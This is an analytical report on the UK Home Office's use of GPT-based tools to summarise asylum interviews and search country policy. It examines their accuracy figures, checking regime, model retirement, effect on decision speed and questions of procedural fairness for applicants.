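# ChatGPT in UK asylum decisions: fairness, data protection, appeals and accountability after the 2026 Open Rights Group report

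## How an asylum claim is decided and what the two AI tools do

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decides whether people who claim asylum can stay as refugees. Its caseworkers make these decisions, and they now have two tools that use generative AI, which is software that composes text. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarises the interview in which an applicant explains why they fear going home. Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the applicant's country and Home Office policy on claims from it. Caseworkers read the text these tools produce while deciding a claim, but neither tool issues a decision.

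Public knowledge of the tools comes mainly from two documents. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) is a short account of the department's own pilots. The Open Rights Group published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* on 12 October 2026, after a six-month investigation.

The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, campaigns to ban AI in immigration decisions and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. That gives it a reason to read ambiguous answers unfavourably, but the answers themselves are official. They come from ministers' replies to written questions by two MPs, two ministerial letters and six freedom of information responses. The group had earlier commissioned a legal opinion from the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, which it published in March 2026 as *The Use of Artificial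 Intelligence Tools by Government*.

### From registration to appeal

An adult's claim goes through four stages, which Allen, Masters and Jackson set out in the legal opinion. (Children have separate rules, and a streamlined process exists for claims that are plainly well founded.)

Registration comes first. The applicant provides biometric information, answers questions in a screening interview and hands over any relevant documents.

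The applicant is then supposed to set out the claim in detail at the substantive interview. It takes place in private, face to face or by video, in the applicant's first language or another that they understand. The Home Office advises people to keep the whole day free for it. Staff usually record the audio and type it up, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The department has also begun to introduce a "digital interviewing capability" that produces the transcript, but the barristers could not establish how it works or how much of it is AI. ACS summarises only the transcript, so any transcription error reaches the model as if it were what the applicant said.

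The Home Office keeps the interview transcript and recording and makes both available to the applicant or their lawyer. Applicants may also correct the interview record, as Sam Illingworth, who writes the newsletter Slow AI, points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026). There is no step for correcting the AI summary, which applicants do not see.

A caseworker then decides the claim in writing. They can grant refugee status, humanitarian protection or limited permission to stay, or they can refuse. Caseworkers are not judges, but the Immigration Rules require them to know the standards of asylum and refugee law. The caseworker who decides the claim may not have conducted the interview. A caseworker who didn't has no memory of the applicant to compare with the written record, and a summary is the quickest way for them to become familiar with the case.

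A refused applicant can usually appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge hears the case. The government has proposed a new independent body for appeals.

The Home Office wants to speed up the third stage. At the end of September 2025, 62,171 cases covering 80,841 people were waiting for a first decision, even though the number of cases had fallen by 36% over the year.

### The legal test

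The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee, in outline, as someone who cannot live safely in any part of their own country because they have a well-founded fear of persecution. The persecution must be based on race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, a category that can cover sexual orientation. The UK may not send a refugee back to a place where their life or freedom would be at risk for one of those reasons.

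A "well-founded fear" has a subjective part, that the applicant is afraid, and an objective part, that the facts support the fear. Section 32 of the Nationality and Borders Act 2022 splits the test into two stages, each with its own standard of proof.

At the first stage, the caseworker asks whether the applicant has a characteristic that would cause them to fear persecution for a Convention reason, and whether they do in fact fear it. The caseworker decides both questions on the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. At the second stage, the caseworker asks whether there is a reasonable likelihood that the applicant, if returned, would be persecuted because of that characteristic and would lack protection.

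A man might say that he is gay and that the police in his home town have started to detain gay men. The caseworker first decides whether he is more likely than not to be gay, and whether he is more likely than not to be afraid for that reason. The caseworker goes on to ask whether there is a "reasonable likelihood" that he would be persecuted on return only if both answers are yes. This second standard is lower, so a caseworker may think that persecution will probably not happen and still have to recognise him as a refugee. The stricter standard applies to the part of the claim that depends most on his own account. A detail from the interview, such as when he first told anyone or why he once went back to the town after leaving it, can lead the caseworker to refuse the claim before considering the risk.

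The Immigration Rules require caseworkers to consider all the relevant facts about the applicant and the country. The barristers trace the same duty to the Court of Appeal's decision in *Karanakaran* (2000), where Lord Justice Sedley held that decision-makers are "required to take everything material into account" and to give each item the weight it deserves. He added that no probabilistic cut-off applied. Parliament has since introduced one at the first stage through the 2022 Act, so that part of his judgment no longer fully describes the law, but caseworkers must still consider everything material.

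The evidence in a typical claim is mostly the applicant's testimony and information about the country. ACS summarises the testimony, and APS summarises the country information. This division matches the two stages of section 32 only roughly, because country information also helps a caseworker judge whether the applicant is telling the truth, as the UN refugee agency's handbook stresses. An APS answer can therefore affect the first stage as well as the second. According to the Home Office's description, neither tool reads medical reports, expert statements or letters that the applicant has handed in.

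### Asylum Case Summarisation

ACS starts from a finished interview transcript. According to the Home Office, a large language model extracts information from the transcript and returns a concise summary. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It generates its answer a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the instruction, the transcript, the text already generated and the patterns learned in training.

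The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt, the instruction given to the model. A prompt can set the summary's length and headings, whether it keeps dates and the applicant's own phrases, and what the model does when two interview answers conflict. A caseworker who starts with a list of apparent contradictions approaches the case differently from one who starts with a plain statement of why the applicant fears return. Outsiders cannot tell which of these ACS produces, but caseworkers in the pilot said the summary refreshed their memory and orientated them to the basis of the claim, which suggests something closer to the plain statement.

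Of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey after the first phase, 77% felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. Some interviewees complained that the summary did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, and the Home Office wrote that it could revisit that choice.

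The lack of page references is an important omission. A caseworker who doubts a sentence in the summary has to search a 50-page document for a passage that the model may have paraphrased beyond recognition, or that may not exist. With a page number beside each statement, they could check it in a few seconds. This would make errors in the summary much easier to catch, though it would not reveal facts that the summary leaves out.

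The summaries are intended for caseworkers. During the pilot, technical specialists read every summary first and withdrew those they judged inaccurate or incomplete, so caseworkers used only checked summaries. Since the rollout, specialists have looked at only a small sample. The pilot therefore did not test how caseworkers use unchecked summaries, which now make up most of those they receive.

The Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) includes a Home Office statement that ACS does not improve through use. If a caseworker spots a mistake and works around it, the tool does not change. Only the people who maintain it can improve it, by changing the prompt, the model or another part of the software. The paper also reports that the model runs on Microsoft's platform, while the data is stored in Amazon's cloud.

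### Asylum Policy Search

APS works from Home Office documents and does not summarise the applicant's testimony. Its main material is the Country Policy and Information Notes (CPINs), in which the department describes conditions in a country and sets out how caseworkers should treat common types of claim from that country. It also covers a companion series, the Country of Origin Information Requests. An answer from APS can therefore include guidance on how to treat a claim as well as facts about the country.

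The caseworker asks a question through a chat window, and the tool finds relevant material and summarises it. The Home Office gives little more detail. The barristers inferred that caseworkers can type questions freely, and gave the hypothetical example of a request about the risk of violence against gay men in a named country in a named year. Many such tools use a search program to pick out passages that seem to match the question, then a language model to write an answer from them. The Home Office's description fits that design. The search may miss an important paragraph, or the model may misstate one that the search found.

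The answer also depends on how the question is worded. Someone who asks whether the police protect gay men in the capital may get an accurate answer that leaves out the countryside, where the applicant lived. Someone looking through the full CPIN would at least see the relevant heading.

Unlike the pilot version of ACS, APS gives references to its sources. In the Home Office's evaluation, users reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. In their legal opinion, the barristers wrongly assumed that APS gave no references. Their criticism that a caseworker cannot trace the text back to its source is therefore sound for the pilot version of ACS but much weaker for APS.

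Caseworkers use APS both before the asylum interview and when writing the decision, and the Home Office measured time savings at both points. The earlier use has received less attention. A caseworker who prepares for an interview with APS learns from it which features of the country to ask about. If APS leaves one out, the caseworker may never ask about it. The information would then be missing from the interview transcript, so comparing the transcript with its summary would not reveal the gap. Nobody has reported a case of this, but it is possible given how caseworkers use the tool.

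The Home Office says it designed APS so that caseworkers cannot decide a claim with the tool alone and need to open the full country document. It also describes ACS as an aid that does not replace any part of the decision. Three-quarters of respondents to the APS survey wanted the tool to do more, for instance by drawing on more sources. The department replied that it had deliberately limited the tool's functions to protect caseworkers' independence.

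### Why a summary differs from a search result

The Open Rights Group emphasises that both tools generate new text and can filter, reframe or omit facts in the process. An ordinary search tool would display only words from the record. If a caseworker searched a transcript for "police", for example, the tool would show the applicant's own sentences containing that word. It might miss a passage where the applicant said "officers", and the sentences it showed could mislead out of context.

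A generative model offers no such assurance. Johari (2026), writing on the blog of the Refugee Law Initiative, describes it as reconstructing testimony by producing new sentences, which are shaped by its training data, the framing of its prompt and the pressure to compress. In an invented example, an applicant says, "My cousin told me that men came to the house twice. I had already gone." A summary might read, "The applicant received threats from unknown men." But the applicant did not say that the men made threats, and he did not meet them but heard about their visits from his cousin. A caseworker who later finds the original passage might mistake the model's error for an inconsistency in the applicant's story.

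Human summaries have the same weakness, and caseworkers wrote notes on interviews long before ACS. But caseworkers have to read the transcript to write their own notes, whereas ACS gives them a note before they have read the transcript.

APS falls between the two kinds of tool because it retrieves documents and then rewrites them. Its references are to public Home Office texts, so a lawyer who suspects that a caseworker has misunderstood the situation in a country can check the CPIN. The equivalent source for ACS is the applicant's interview, which only the Home Office and the applicant's side have.

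### How the tools came into use

The Home Office piloted each tool in two of its decision-making units, with a comparison group that worked without it. The pilot dates come from the department's evaluation, and the rollout dates from the Open Rights Group.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May to June 2024 | First ACS pilot: 60 caseworkers use the tool and 15 work without it |
| September to October 2024 | Second ACS pilot, in the same units: 45 with the tool, 15 without |
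| October to December 2024 | APS pilot, in two other units: 50 with the tool, 30 without |
| 29 April 2025 | The Home Office publishes its evaluation |
| July 2025 | APS reaches all asylum caseworkers |
| March 2026 | The Open Rights Group publishes the legal opinion |
| April 2026 | ACS reaches all asylum caseworkers |
| 12 October 2026 | The Open Rights Group publishes its report and calls for suspension |

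On the day the evaluation was published, the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN) reported that the Home Office planned to use AI more widely in asylum casework. The evaluation, however, warned that the pilots were small and the units were not representative. It recommended that the department deal with the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and carry out a full evaluation afterwards. According to Illingworth, no public evaluation of the rollout had appeared by late October 2026.

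ACS also seems to have been introduced later than planned. The barristers understood that it would go live in January 2026, but the Open Rights Group dates its full rollout to three months later. The group says both tools are used in every asylum decision. The rollout dates support only the slightly weaker claim that every caseworker has access to them.

### What "ChatGPT" means here

ChatGPT is OpenAI's public chatbot. GPT-4o is one of the models that have powered it, and other organisations can build their own software on the same model. The Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office has built both tools on GPT-4o, which they use through Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for running AI models in its cloud. "ChatGPT" in the report's title is shorthand for this arrangement, which is different from a caseworker pasting an interview into the ChatGPT website. The difference matters most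 for data protection, because a company may handle a government customer's data on different terms from those it offers the public.

By the time ACS reached every caseworker, "ChatGPT" had become an even less accurate name for it. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, but that developers using the model through its programming interface would see no change for the time being. From April 2026, caseworkers across the country were therefore using summaries from a model that ChatGPT no longer offered.

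The Home Office has not publicly confirmed the model's name. Its evaluation refers only to "a Large Language Model", and Illingworth found no published government document that identifies it. In its January 2026 paper, the Open Rights Group wrote that ACS used GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, which drew on official documents obtained by the campaign group Foxglove, refers to a "GPT-4-based model". These earlier accounts may have named the model loosely, or the model may have changed, because the oldest version of GPT-4o dates from 13 May 2024, the month the first ACS pilot began, and the developers must have built the tool before then. The accounts agree only that the model belongs to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the most recent and most specific report identifies it as GPT-4o.

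### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is old by the standards of the field, and its suppliers are withdrawing it. On 14 October 2026, two days after the Open Rights Group published its report, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from its API on 14 January 2027. It recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement.

That date applies to customers who buy access from OpenAI directly. Microsoft sets its own retirement dates for the models it hosts, and according to an answer on its question-and-answer forum, customers should not plan around OpenAI's notices about ChatGPT. If the Home Office uses Azure, as reported, Microsoft's earlier date applies. In June 2026, Microsoft's schedule listed every standard version of GPT-4o for retirement on 1 October 2026, with gpt-5.1 as the replacement. Customers who had trained a customised version of GPT-4o could keep it for another year, but nothing suggests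 that the Home Office has one.

If Microsoft kept to its October date, it retired GPT-4o from the service eleven days before the Open Rights Group published a report about the model's use. According to another answer on Microsoft's forum, the company automatically upgraded some older GPT-4o deployments to gpt-5.1 when those versions retired. The Home Office may have moved to gpt-5.1 in this way, chosen a different successor or obtained more time. It has not published the name of the model the tools use now, and it never published the name of the old one.

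A newer model will probably write better summaries, since gpt-5.1 came out about a year and a half after the first GPT-4o, but the summaries will also be different. A prompt tuned to make GPT-4o keep the right details may lead its successor to keep others, and the people who rely on the summaries would have no obvious way to notice. OpenAI advises customers to compare both models on representative requests before switching. For ACS, that would mean summarising old transcripts again and having specialists mark the new summaries against the transcripts. Without such a test, the accuracy figures from the 2024 pilot may not apply to current summaries, because the Home Office may no longer use the model it piloted.

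## How often the summaries fail, and in what ways

There are two sets of figures on the accuracy of ACS summaries. In the 2024 pilot, Home Office specialists rejected 9% of them. In checks on live cases between April and July 2026, 22% of a sample failed a first review and 15% of the sample failed a second. The specialists marked different things in the pilot and the live checks, and it is not clear how they chose the live sample, so neither set of figures gives a firm estimate of how often ACS misreports an interview. Nobody has published an accuracy figure for APS.

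### The 2024 pilot

Caseworkers in the ACS pilot logged details of each case they handled, 334 in the group with the tool and 95 in the group without it. Technical specialists, who advise caseworkers and check their work, withdrew 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office did not say how many summaries the percentage was based on, or how many of the withdrawn ones contained a false statement and how many left out something important. The barristers who wrote the legal opinion for the Open Rights Group complained that they could not tell whether the model had made up facts or summarised real ones badly.

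The pilot's other warning sign is that six of the 26 caseworkers who answered its survey (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. Another 34 caseworkers in the test group did not reply, so the figure is weak evidence about caseworkers in general, although the Open Rights Group presents it that way. A second survey after the autumn phase drew six replies, which the Home Office left out of its analysis. The doubts in the first survey still matter because those six caseworkers had seen only summaries that a specialist had already approved.

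The Home Office reported that ACS cut the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts by an average of 23 minutes, or 32%, which implies a review took roughly 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. APS saved 37 minutes a case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the government claimed that the two tools together could save up to an hour per case. That figure adds the results of two pilots in different units, neither of which tested the tools together.

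Caseworkers recorded their own times, which the Home Office lists among the pilots' weaknesses. The ACS figure also covers only caseworkers' time, not the hours specialists spent reading every summary. The Home Office wrote that it would need a larger sample and the full costs of deployment before it could judge value for money. It has defended the methods. In a written parliamentary answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, a minister said that the Cabinet Office had reviewed and agreed them.

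### How the Home Office judged decision quality

The pilots were also meant to test whether the tools affected the quality of decisions. Assessors checked a small sample of finished decisions from the groups with and without each tool, and recorded their verdicts in Calibre, the Home Office's system for quality checks on asylum work. The share of decisions they "sustained" was similar in both groups, and nobody gave ACS as a reason for not sustaining one. The Home Office concluded that the tools had neither improved nor harmed decision quality.

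The legal opinion for the Open Rights Group calls this test inadequate. The barristers understood it as a comparison of outcomes, in which similar proportions of decisions had gone the same way in the two groups. They seem to have misread it. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), explains the scoring in an inspection report that ministers published in June 2026. As Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, sets out, Calibre assessors grade a decision from 1 to 5 according to the errors they find:

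| Score | Meaning | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few minor errors or none | Satisfactory |
| 2 | More minor errors | Satisfactory |
| 3 | At least one significant error | Unsatisfactory |
| 4 | At least one "fail" error, but the outcome is probably correct | Unsatisfactory |
| 5 | At least one "fail" error, and the outcome is probably wrong or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding | Unsatisfactory |

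A "sustained" decision is probably one that an assessor upheld, whether it granted or refused asylum, so this is a better test than the barristers thought.

Their main objection still stands after the correction. Caseworkers have to consider every material fact, so the barristers argue that the Home Office should have measured whether the tools picked out those facts and reported them correctly. Calibre instead grades the caseworker's decision. Alex Norris, then the minister for asylum, told MPs in April 2026 that under the quality framework, assessors check whether the caseworker has considered all the documents submitted (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). An assessor might notice a missing fact that way, but would not be comparing the AI summary with the transcript.

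The test was probably also too weak to detect moderate harm. Tuckett reports that only 51% of routinely sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to March 2025, a period that includes all of the pilots, and that 7% fell into the worst category. When about half of all decisions already have serious faults, a small increase is hard to detect. If assessors had reviewed 50 decisions from each group, the satisfactory shares would have had to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The Home Office did not publish how many decisions they reviewed.

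The assessors' reliability is also in doubt. Senior caseworkers check technical specialists' assessments, and in the same year they rated only 28% of the assessments of decisions as satisfactory. Tuckett's inspectors also could not reconcile Calibre's figures with the Home Office's own. For the year to October 2025, they calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's figure was 62%. Technical specialists approved or rejected the ACS summaries in the pilot, so the 9% figure depends on their judgement too.

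The quality test covered only decisions made with summaries that specialists had approved, so it could not measure how a bad summary affects a decision.

### The live checks of April to July 2026

Specialists checked 203 summaries in these four months. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the main results from the October 2026 report, and Illingworth adds the number of passes. Any summary that fails or that the first reviewer flags is supposed to get a second review.

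| Result | Summaries | Share of the 203 checked |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first review | 139 | 68% |
| Failed the first review | 45 | 22% |
| Neither passed nor failed at first | 19 | 9% |
| Failed the second review, out of 56 that had one | 30 | 15% |

The 19 in the third row is calculated by subtracting the passes and failures from the total. These may be the summaries that reviewers flagged but did not fail. If so, 64 summaries should have gone to a second review, eight more than did. Those eight may still have been waiting for review when the Home Office answered. If all eight later failed, the second-stage figure would rise from 15% to 19%.

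At least 11 of the 30 must have failed both times. Illingworth writes that the 30 "failed again", but up to 19 of them may not have failed the first time.

If the second review lets a more senior specialist correct hasty verdicts, 15% is the better estimate, because 26 of the 56 summaries did not fail on a second look. But 15% may be too low, because summaries that pass the first review do not normally get a second one, so a serious error that the first reviewer missed would usually go uncounted.

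Both figures are also uncertain because the sample was small. If the specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, the 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 28% for the first-stage failure rate and about 11% to 20% for the second-stage rate. If they picked summaries that looked doubtful, or took them from a few units, these intervals do not apply and the true rates could lie well outside them.

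The Open Rights Group concludes that error rates are higher in live use than in the pilot. The raw figures support this. If the pilot's 9% came from about 334 summaries, one for each logged case, its interval would be roughly 6% to 13%, which is below the first-stage interval and overlaps slightly with the second-stage one. But the pilot and the live review applied different standards. Specialists in the pilot could reject a summary for missing information. The live marking form gives omissions less weight, which should have lowered the live failure rate, but reviewers could also fail a summary for being unhelpful, which should have raised it. The pilot also took place in two units that happened to be available, and the prompt or the model may have changed since.

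A failure rate is also hard to judge without a standard to compare it with. The barristers found no published statement of the error rate the Home Office would accept, and they acknowledge that there is no generally accepted benchmark for this kind of tool. They still thought 9% was worryingly high when a mistake could send someone back to persecution. The government's own Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds tools for public services, advises departments to decide before introducing a tool whether to compare it with an expert or an average worker. Nobody appears to have made such a comparison for ACS by asking caseworkers to summarise the same transcripts and marking their notes on the same form. The case for ACS would be much stronger if human notes failed 30% of the time than if they failed 5% of the time.

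### What the marking form counts as a failure

In September 2026 the Home Office explained its marking rules in reply to a freedom of information request. According to Illingworth, who quotes the reply, specialists score each summary on five criteria. A summary fails if it scores 2 or below for "consistency", which measures whether it agrees with the facts in the transcript, or if it is judged "not useful as a case-orientation aid", meaning that it would not help a caseworker become familiar with the case.

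Relevance, another of the five criteria, measures whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Specialists score it, but a summary cannot fail because of a low relevance score alone.

A reviewer could still fail a summary with a grave omission by calling it not useful. But they might not, because a summary can orientate a reader well and still lack a fact the claim depends on. A caseworker who reads "The applicant fears the police because of his political activity" learns what kind of case they have, which is useful even if the summary leaves out the arrest warrant.

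The published failure rates count an omission only if the reviewer thought it bad enough to make the summary useless. This rule makes some sense if ACS is, as the Home Office says, an aid for caseworkers who will read the whole transcript anyway. They will find the missing fact later, whereas a false statement could mislead them. But if a caseworker relies on the summary, an omission is arguably worse, because they can check a false statement against the transcript, but nothing in the summary prompts them to look for a missing fact. The Home Office has not released the relevance scores that would show how many summaries left out important facts without being counted as failures for it.

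### How much goes unchecked

The Open Rights Group says that specialists checked "just 0.3%" of the summaries generated between April and July. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS generated, so the calculation divides the 203 summaries checked by about 70,000, which is four months at an average of 17,515 cases a month. Illingworth, who sets out this arithmetic, says that the result is an estimate and that the Home Office could replace it with the actual number.

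The estimate probably overstates the number of summaries. Tuckett reports that the queue for a first decision fell below 50,000 cases in November 2025. At 17,515 cases a month, caseworkers would clear that queue in about three months if no new claims arrived. The monthly average probably includes cases at several stages, or counts the same case in more than one month, and many of those cases would not have produced a new interview transcript. A minister also told MPs in April that the department had yet to roll out ACS operationally. If that was right, ACS was not in full use for the whole period.

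If ACS wrote fewer summaries, specialists checked a larger share of them, though perhaps not much larger. If it wrote 20,000 in the four months, they checked 1%. Tuckett reports that the Home Office aims to sample 2% of asylum decisions for quality. The 203 checks would reach 2% only if ACS had written about 10,000 summaries or fewer.

The share of summaries checked has little effect on how precisely the failure rate is known, because a random sample of 203 gives almost the same margin of error whether it comes from 10,000 summaries or 70,000. But the share does determine how many bad summaries reach caseworkers undetected. At a failure rate of 15%, there would be about 1,500 failures in 10,000 summaries or about 10,500 in 70,000, of which specialists found a few dozen.

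The remaining safeguard is for caseworkers to report the problems they spot. Illingworth found that the inbox for these reports received seven in four months. He attributes the low number to the inbox rather than the quality of the summaries, because people under-report through every voluntary channel. The specialists' results support him, since they failed 45 of 203 summaries, while caseworkers reported problems with only seven out of many thousands. Caseworkers either seldom notice the errors or notice them and do not report them.

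### The kinds of error

The Home Office has not published a breakdown of what was wrong with the failed summaries. In their legal opinion for the Open Rights Group, barristers write that a language model summarising a text can invent details, known as hallucination, or omit or misstate what the text says. They attribute omissions and misstatements to several tendencies of the models, including neglecting the middle of a long text.

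An invented case shows how these errors can occur together. A woman says early in her interview that she handed out leaflets for an opposition party. About halfway through, when asked about her sister, she mentions that the police came to the sister's house with her photograph a week after she fled. Near the end, she says she once flew home for four days to bury her father. The summary reads: "The applicant was a member of an opposition party and was arrested for distributing leaflets. She later returned to her country voluntarily."

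The model invented the arrest. "Member" is a distortion, because people hand out leaflets for parties they have not joined. The last sentence is true but misleading because it leaves out the funeral, so a caseworker could take the trip as a sign that she was not afraid. The summary also omits the photograph, which comes up in the middle of the transcript and is the best evidence that the police are looking for her. A specialist using the Home Office's form ought to fail this summary for the invented arrest, but could pass one whose only error was omitting the photograph.

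The barristers rely on research from 2024 for the less obvious errors. They cite *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, by Wan, Vig and colleagues, on how models neglect the middle of long texts. An asylum transcript follows the order of the interviewer's questions, so the most important answer may come anywhere, including the middle. They also cite *Salient Information Prompting to Steer Content in Prompt-based Abstractive Summarization*, by Xu, Karim and colleagues, on how models choose what to keep. It suggests that the wording of the prompt affects how well a model picks out the important points, which gives outsiders a practical reason to want to see the unpublished ACS prompt.

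The barristers also cite *Reading Subtext* by Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, in which writers evaluated summaries of short stories. The barristers conclude from this study that models struggle with what a narrative implies but does not state. They expect this to matter in asylum interviews, where people may describe painful events indirectly. They also warn that models may do worse with cultures that English-language texts describe poorly, which could lead to unequal treatment.

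None of this research measured errors in asylum interviews, and it dates from the year GPT-4o came out. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the improvement may be uneven. In an informal test in October 2026, Illingworth asked four chatbots health questions and found that the errors had gone but the omissions remained. Answering health questions is a different task, but if summaries follow the same pattern, a newer model would raise the pass rate on the Home Office's form, which mainly catches false statements, without reducing omissions.

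Another source of error is that the models usually choose each next word partly by chance, so the same transcript and prompt can produce different summaries. The government's 2024 guidance to civil servants on generative AI, which the barristers quote, warns that these tools "can also offer different responses to the same question". To show how the summaries vary, Illingworth wrote his own version of the unpublished prompt, answered the interview questions himself and ran the summary a hundred times.

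His experiment reproduces the kind of task that ACS performs, but his prompt is a guess, and the Home Office's settings may make its output more or less variable than his. Because all hundred runs use a single interview, they can show how much one applicant's summary depends on chance in his version of the tool, but they can't establish a failure rate for ACS. Chance also matters in the live checks, because a specialist approves one particular summary, and a second run on the same transcript might have produced one that failed.

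Some errors begin before ACS receives the transcript. According to Tuckett, assessors found 36% of the interviews they sampled in the year to October 2025 unsatisfactory. Inspectors found caseworkers who asked applicants to keep their answers short and did not explore material facts properly. Over 80% of the caseworkers who answered questions about interview length felt the time allowed was too short. ACS can summarise such an interview accurately and still give an incomplete account of why someone fled, but specialists would record that summary as a success on their form.

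### What is known about policy search

The APS pilot measured users' confidence in the tool, not its accuracy. Of the 39 people who answered the Home Office survey, 79% (about 31 people) were confident that APS represented the CPINs accurately and 5% (two people) were not. This is somewhat encouraging, and users have some basis for judging because APS gives references they can follow. But someone who does not know the answer to a question will not always recognise a wrong or partial one. According to the legal opinion for the Open Rights Group, government guidance on AI assurance stresses objective, quantitative measurement, which a survey of confidence does not provide.

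APS also works from less direct evidence than ACS does. It summarises CPINs, which are themselves summaries of what others have reported about a country, so even an answer that matches a CPIN exactly will repeat any mistakes in it.

Before ACS was fully operational, the Home Office said in another answer on Parallel Parliament that subject matter experts were still testing APS with the department's Country Policy and Information Team, which specialises in country evidence. Anna Turley, who had succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed that this testing had stopped by August 2026, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. The Open Rights Group says APS now has no continuing check equivalent to the sampling of ACS summaries.

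The Home Office could resume testing fairly easily. It told MPs that it logs every question caseworkers ask APS and can audit them. Country specialists could take a few hundred of those questions, answer them from the full documents and compare their answers with the tool's. This would produce the first accuracy figure for APS.

The only outside assessment so far is part of one paragraph in an inspection that was mainly about other things. Tuckett found that APS had reached every decision-making unit by July 2025 but that "its effectiveness and reliability were varied". He gives no measurements or examples, but the finding is still some evidence because his inspectors visited several units and spoke to people using the tool. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) recounts that the ICIBI referred to the same finding when WIRED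 asked about the tools in October 2026. The Home Office replied that it regularly monitors the tools' performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

In Tuckett's survey of caseworkers, which closed in August 2025, 95 of the 252 respondents had used APS and only six had used ACS. When asked whether the AI tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information, 72 agreed, 21 disagreed, 45 were neutral and the rest marked the question as not applicable. Excluding the last group, only about half agreed.

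The answers do not separate APS from other AI tools, which 38 respondents had used. The inspectors found that some caseworkers had misused Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters. The answers are also inconsistent. 110 people said they had used an AI tool, but 138 gave an opinion on the accuracy of the ones they had used, so at least 28 people rated tools they said they had never tried.

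### Whether the tools have made decisions faster

The Open Rights Group checked the Home Office's own statistics and found that initial asylum decisions had become fewer and slower, although ministers justify the tools mainly by the time they save. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the mean time between the substantive interview and the decision was 29% longer.

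These figures make it hard to claim that ACS has visibly raised output. They do not show that the tools slowed anyone down, because much else changed between the two periods. Most obviously, there were fewer cases to decide. According to Tuckett, the number awaiting a first decision fell from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to about 58,500 in October 2025, and to under 50,000 a month later. Once a department has cleared much of a backlog, its monthly decisions tend to drop even if each caseworker works as quickly as before.

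Staffing is another possible cause. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job. In the inspectors' survey, 70% of respondents wanted to leave within a year. New recruits work more slowly, and training them takes time away from cases. The Home Office had also begun a quality improvement plan in 2025 after years of putting output first, and more careful decisions may take longer.

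The longer average wait after interviews may result from how the average is calculated. The mean covers cases that have been decided, so it rises when caseworkers finally decide cases that have sat untouched for a long time after the interview. Most of the wait is also probably time when nobody is working on the case, so saving 23 minutes of reading would barely change it.

The comparison is particularly hard to interpret for APS. Every caseworker had that tool from July 2025, partway through the 2025 period, so any effect it had is present on both sides of the comparison.

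Caseworkers were divided on whether AI tools had helped their productivity and efficiency. Among the 137 who gave an opinion in Tuckett's survey, 40% agreed that the tools had helped and 28% disagreed. Almost none of them had used ACS yet.

Even if the tools save time, they could cost money overall if they lead to more mistakes. The barristers cite a report in The Times that an asylum appeal costs about £4,000. If the tools save the full hour per case, and we assume a caseworker's time costs £30 an hour, one extra appeal would cancel the savings from about 130 cases. Nobody has published evidence on whether the tools have increased appeals. During the pilots, the Home Office could compare caseworkers who used the tools with groups who worked without them. Since April 2026 every caseworker has had access to both tools, so there is no longer a comparison group.

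## Whether applicants must be told about the AI and shown its summary

Applicants know what they told the interviewer and why it mattered, so they are well placed to catch mistakes in a summary of the interview. The Home Office does not show them the ACS summary or tell them it exists. Data protection law has rules on informing people and correcting their data, separate from the older duty of procedural fairness. The barristers who advised the Open Rights Group expect that the courts will have to decide how that duty applies to AI.

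### What procedural fairness requires

Under the common law duty of procedural fairness, a public body making an important decision about someone must usually tell them the substance of what may count against them and let them answer it. In *Doody* (1993), which concerned how long life prisoners must serve, Lord Mustill said that people can rarely make a worthwhile case without knowing which factors may weigh against them. In *Osborn* (2013), another prison case, the Supreme Court held that fair procedures lead to better decisions and show respect for the people affected.

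How much a public body must disclose depends on the kind of decision and how much harm a mistake could cause. A wrong refusal of asylum can send someone back to torture or death, and the House of Lords held in *Bugdaycay* (1987) that courts must examine such decisions with the greatest rigour. Allen, Masters and Jackson argue that the same considerations require a higher standard of fairness.

Applicants have no general right to see every document on their file before the decision. They already get a long interview and access to the transcript and recording. If the caseworker refuses the claim, they also get written reasons and usually a right of appeal. The dispute is about whether the AI summary introduces something these safeguards do not cover.

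### What applicants know now

Well before it gave ACS to every caseworker, the Home Office had decided not to tell applicants about it. In a 2025 reply to a freedom of information request, which the legal opinion quotes, the department wrote that it had not informed interviewees during the pilot and would not inform applicants after the rollout. It said this was because ACS was "an additional aide" and the caseworker still had to review the full transcript.

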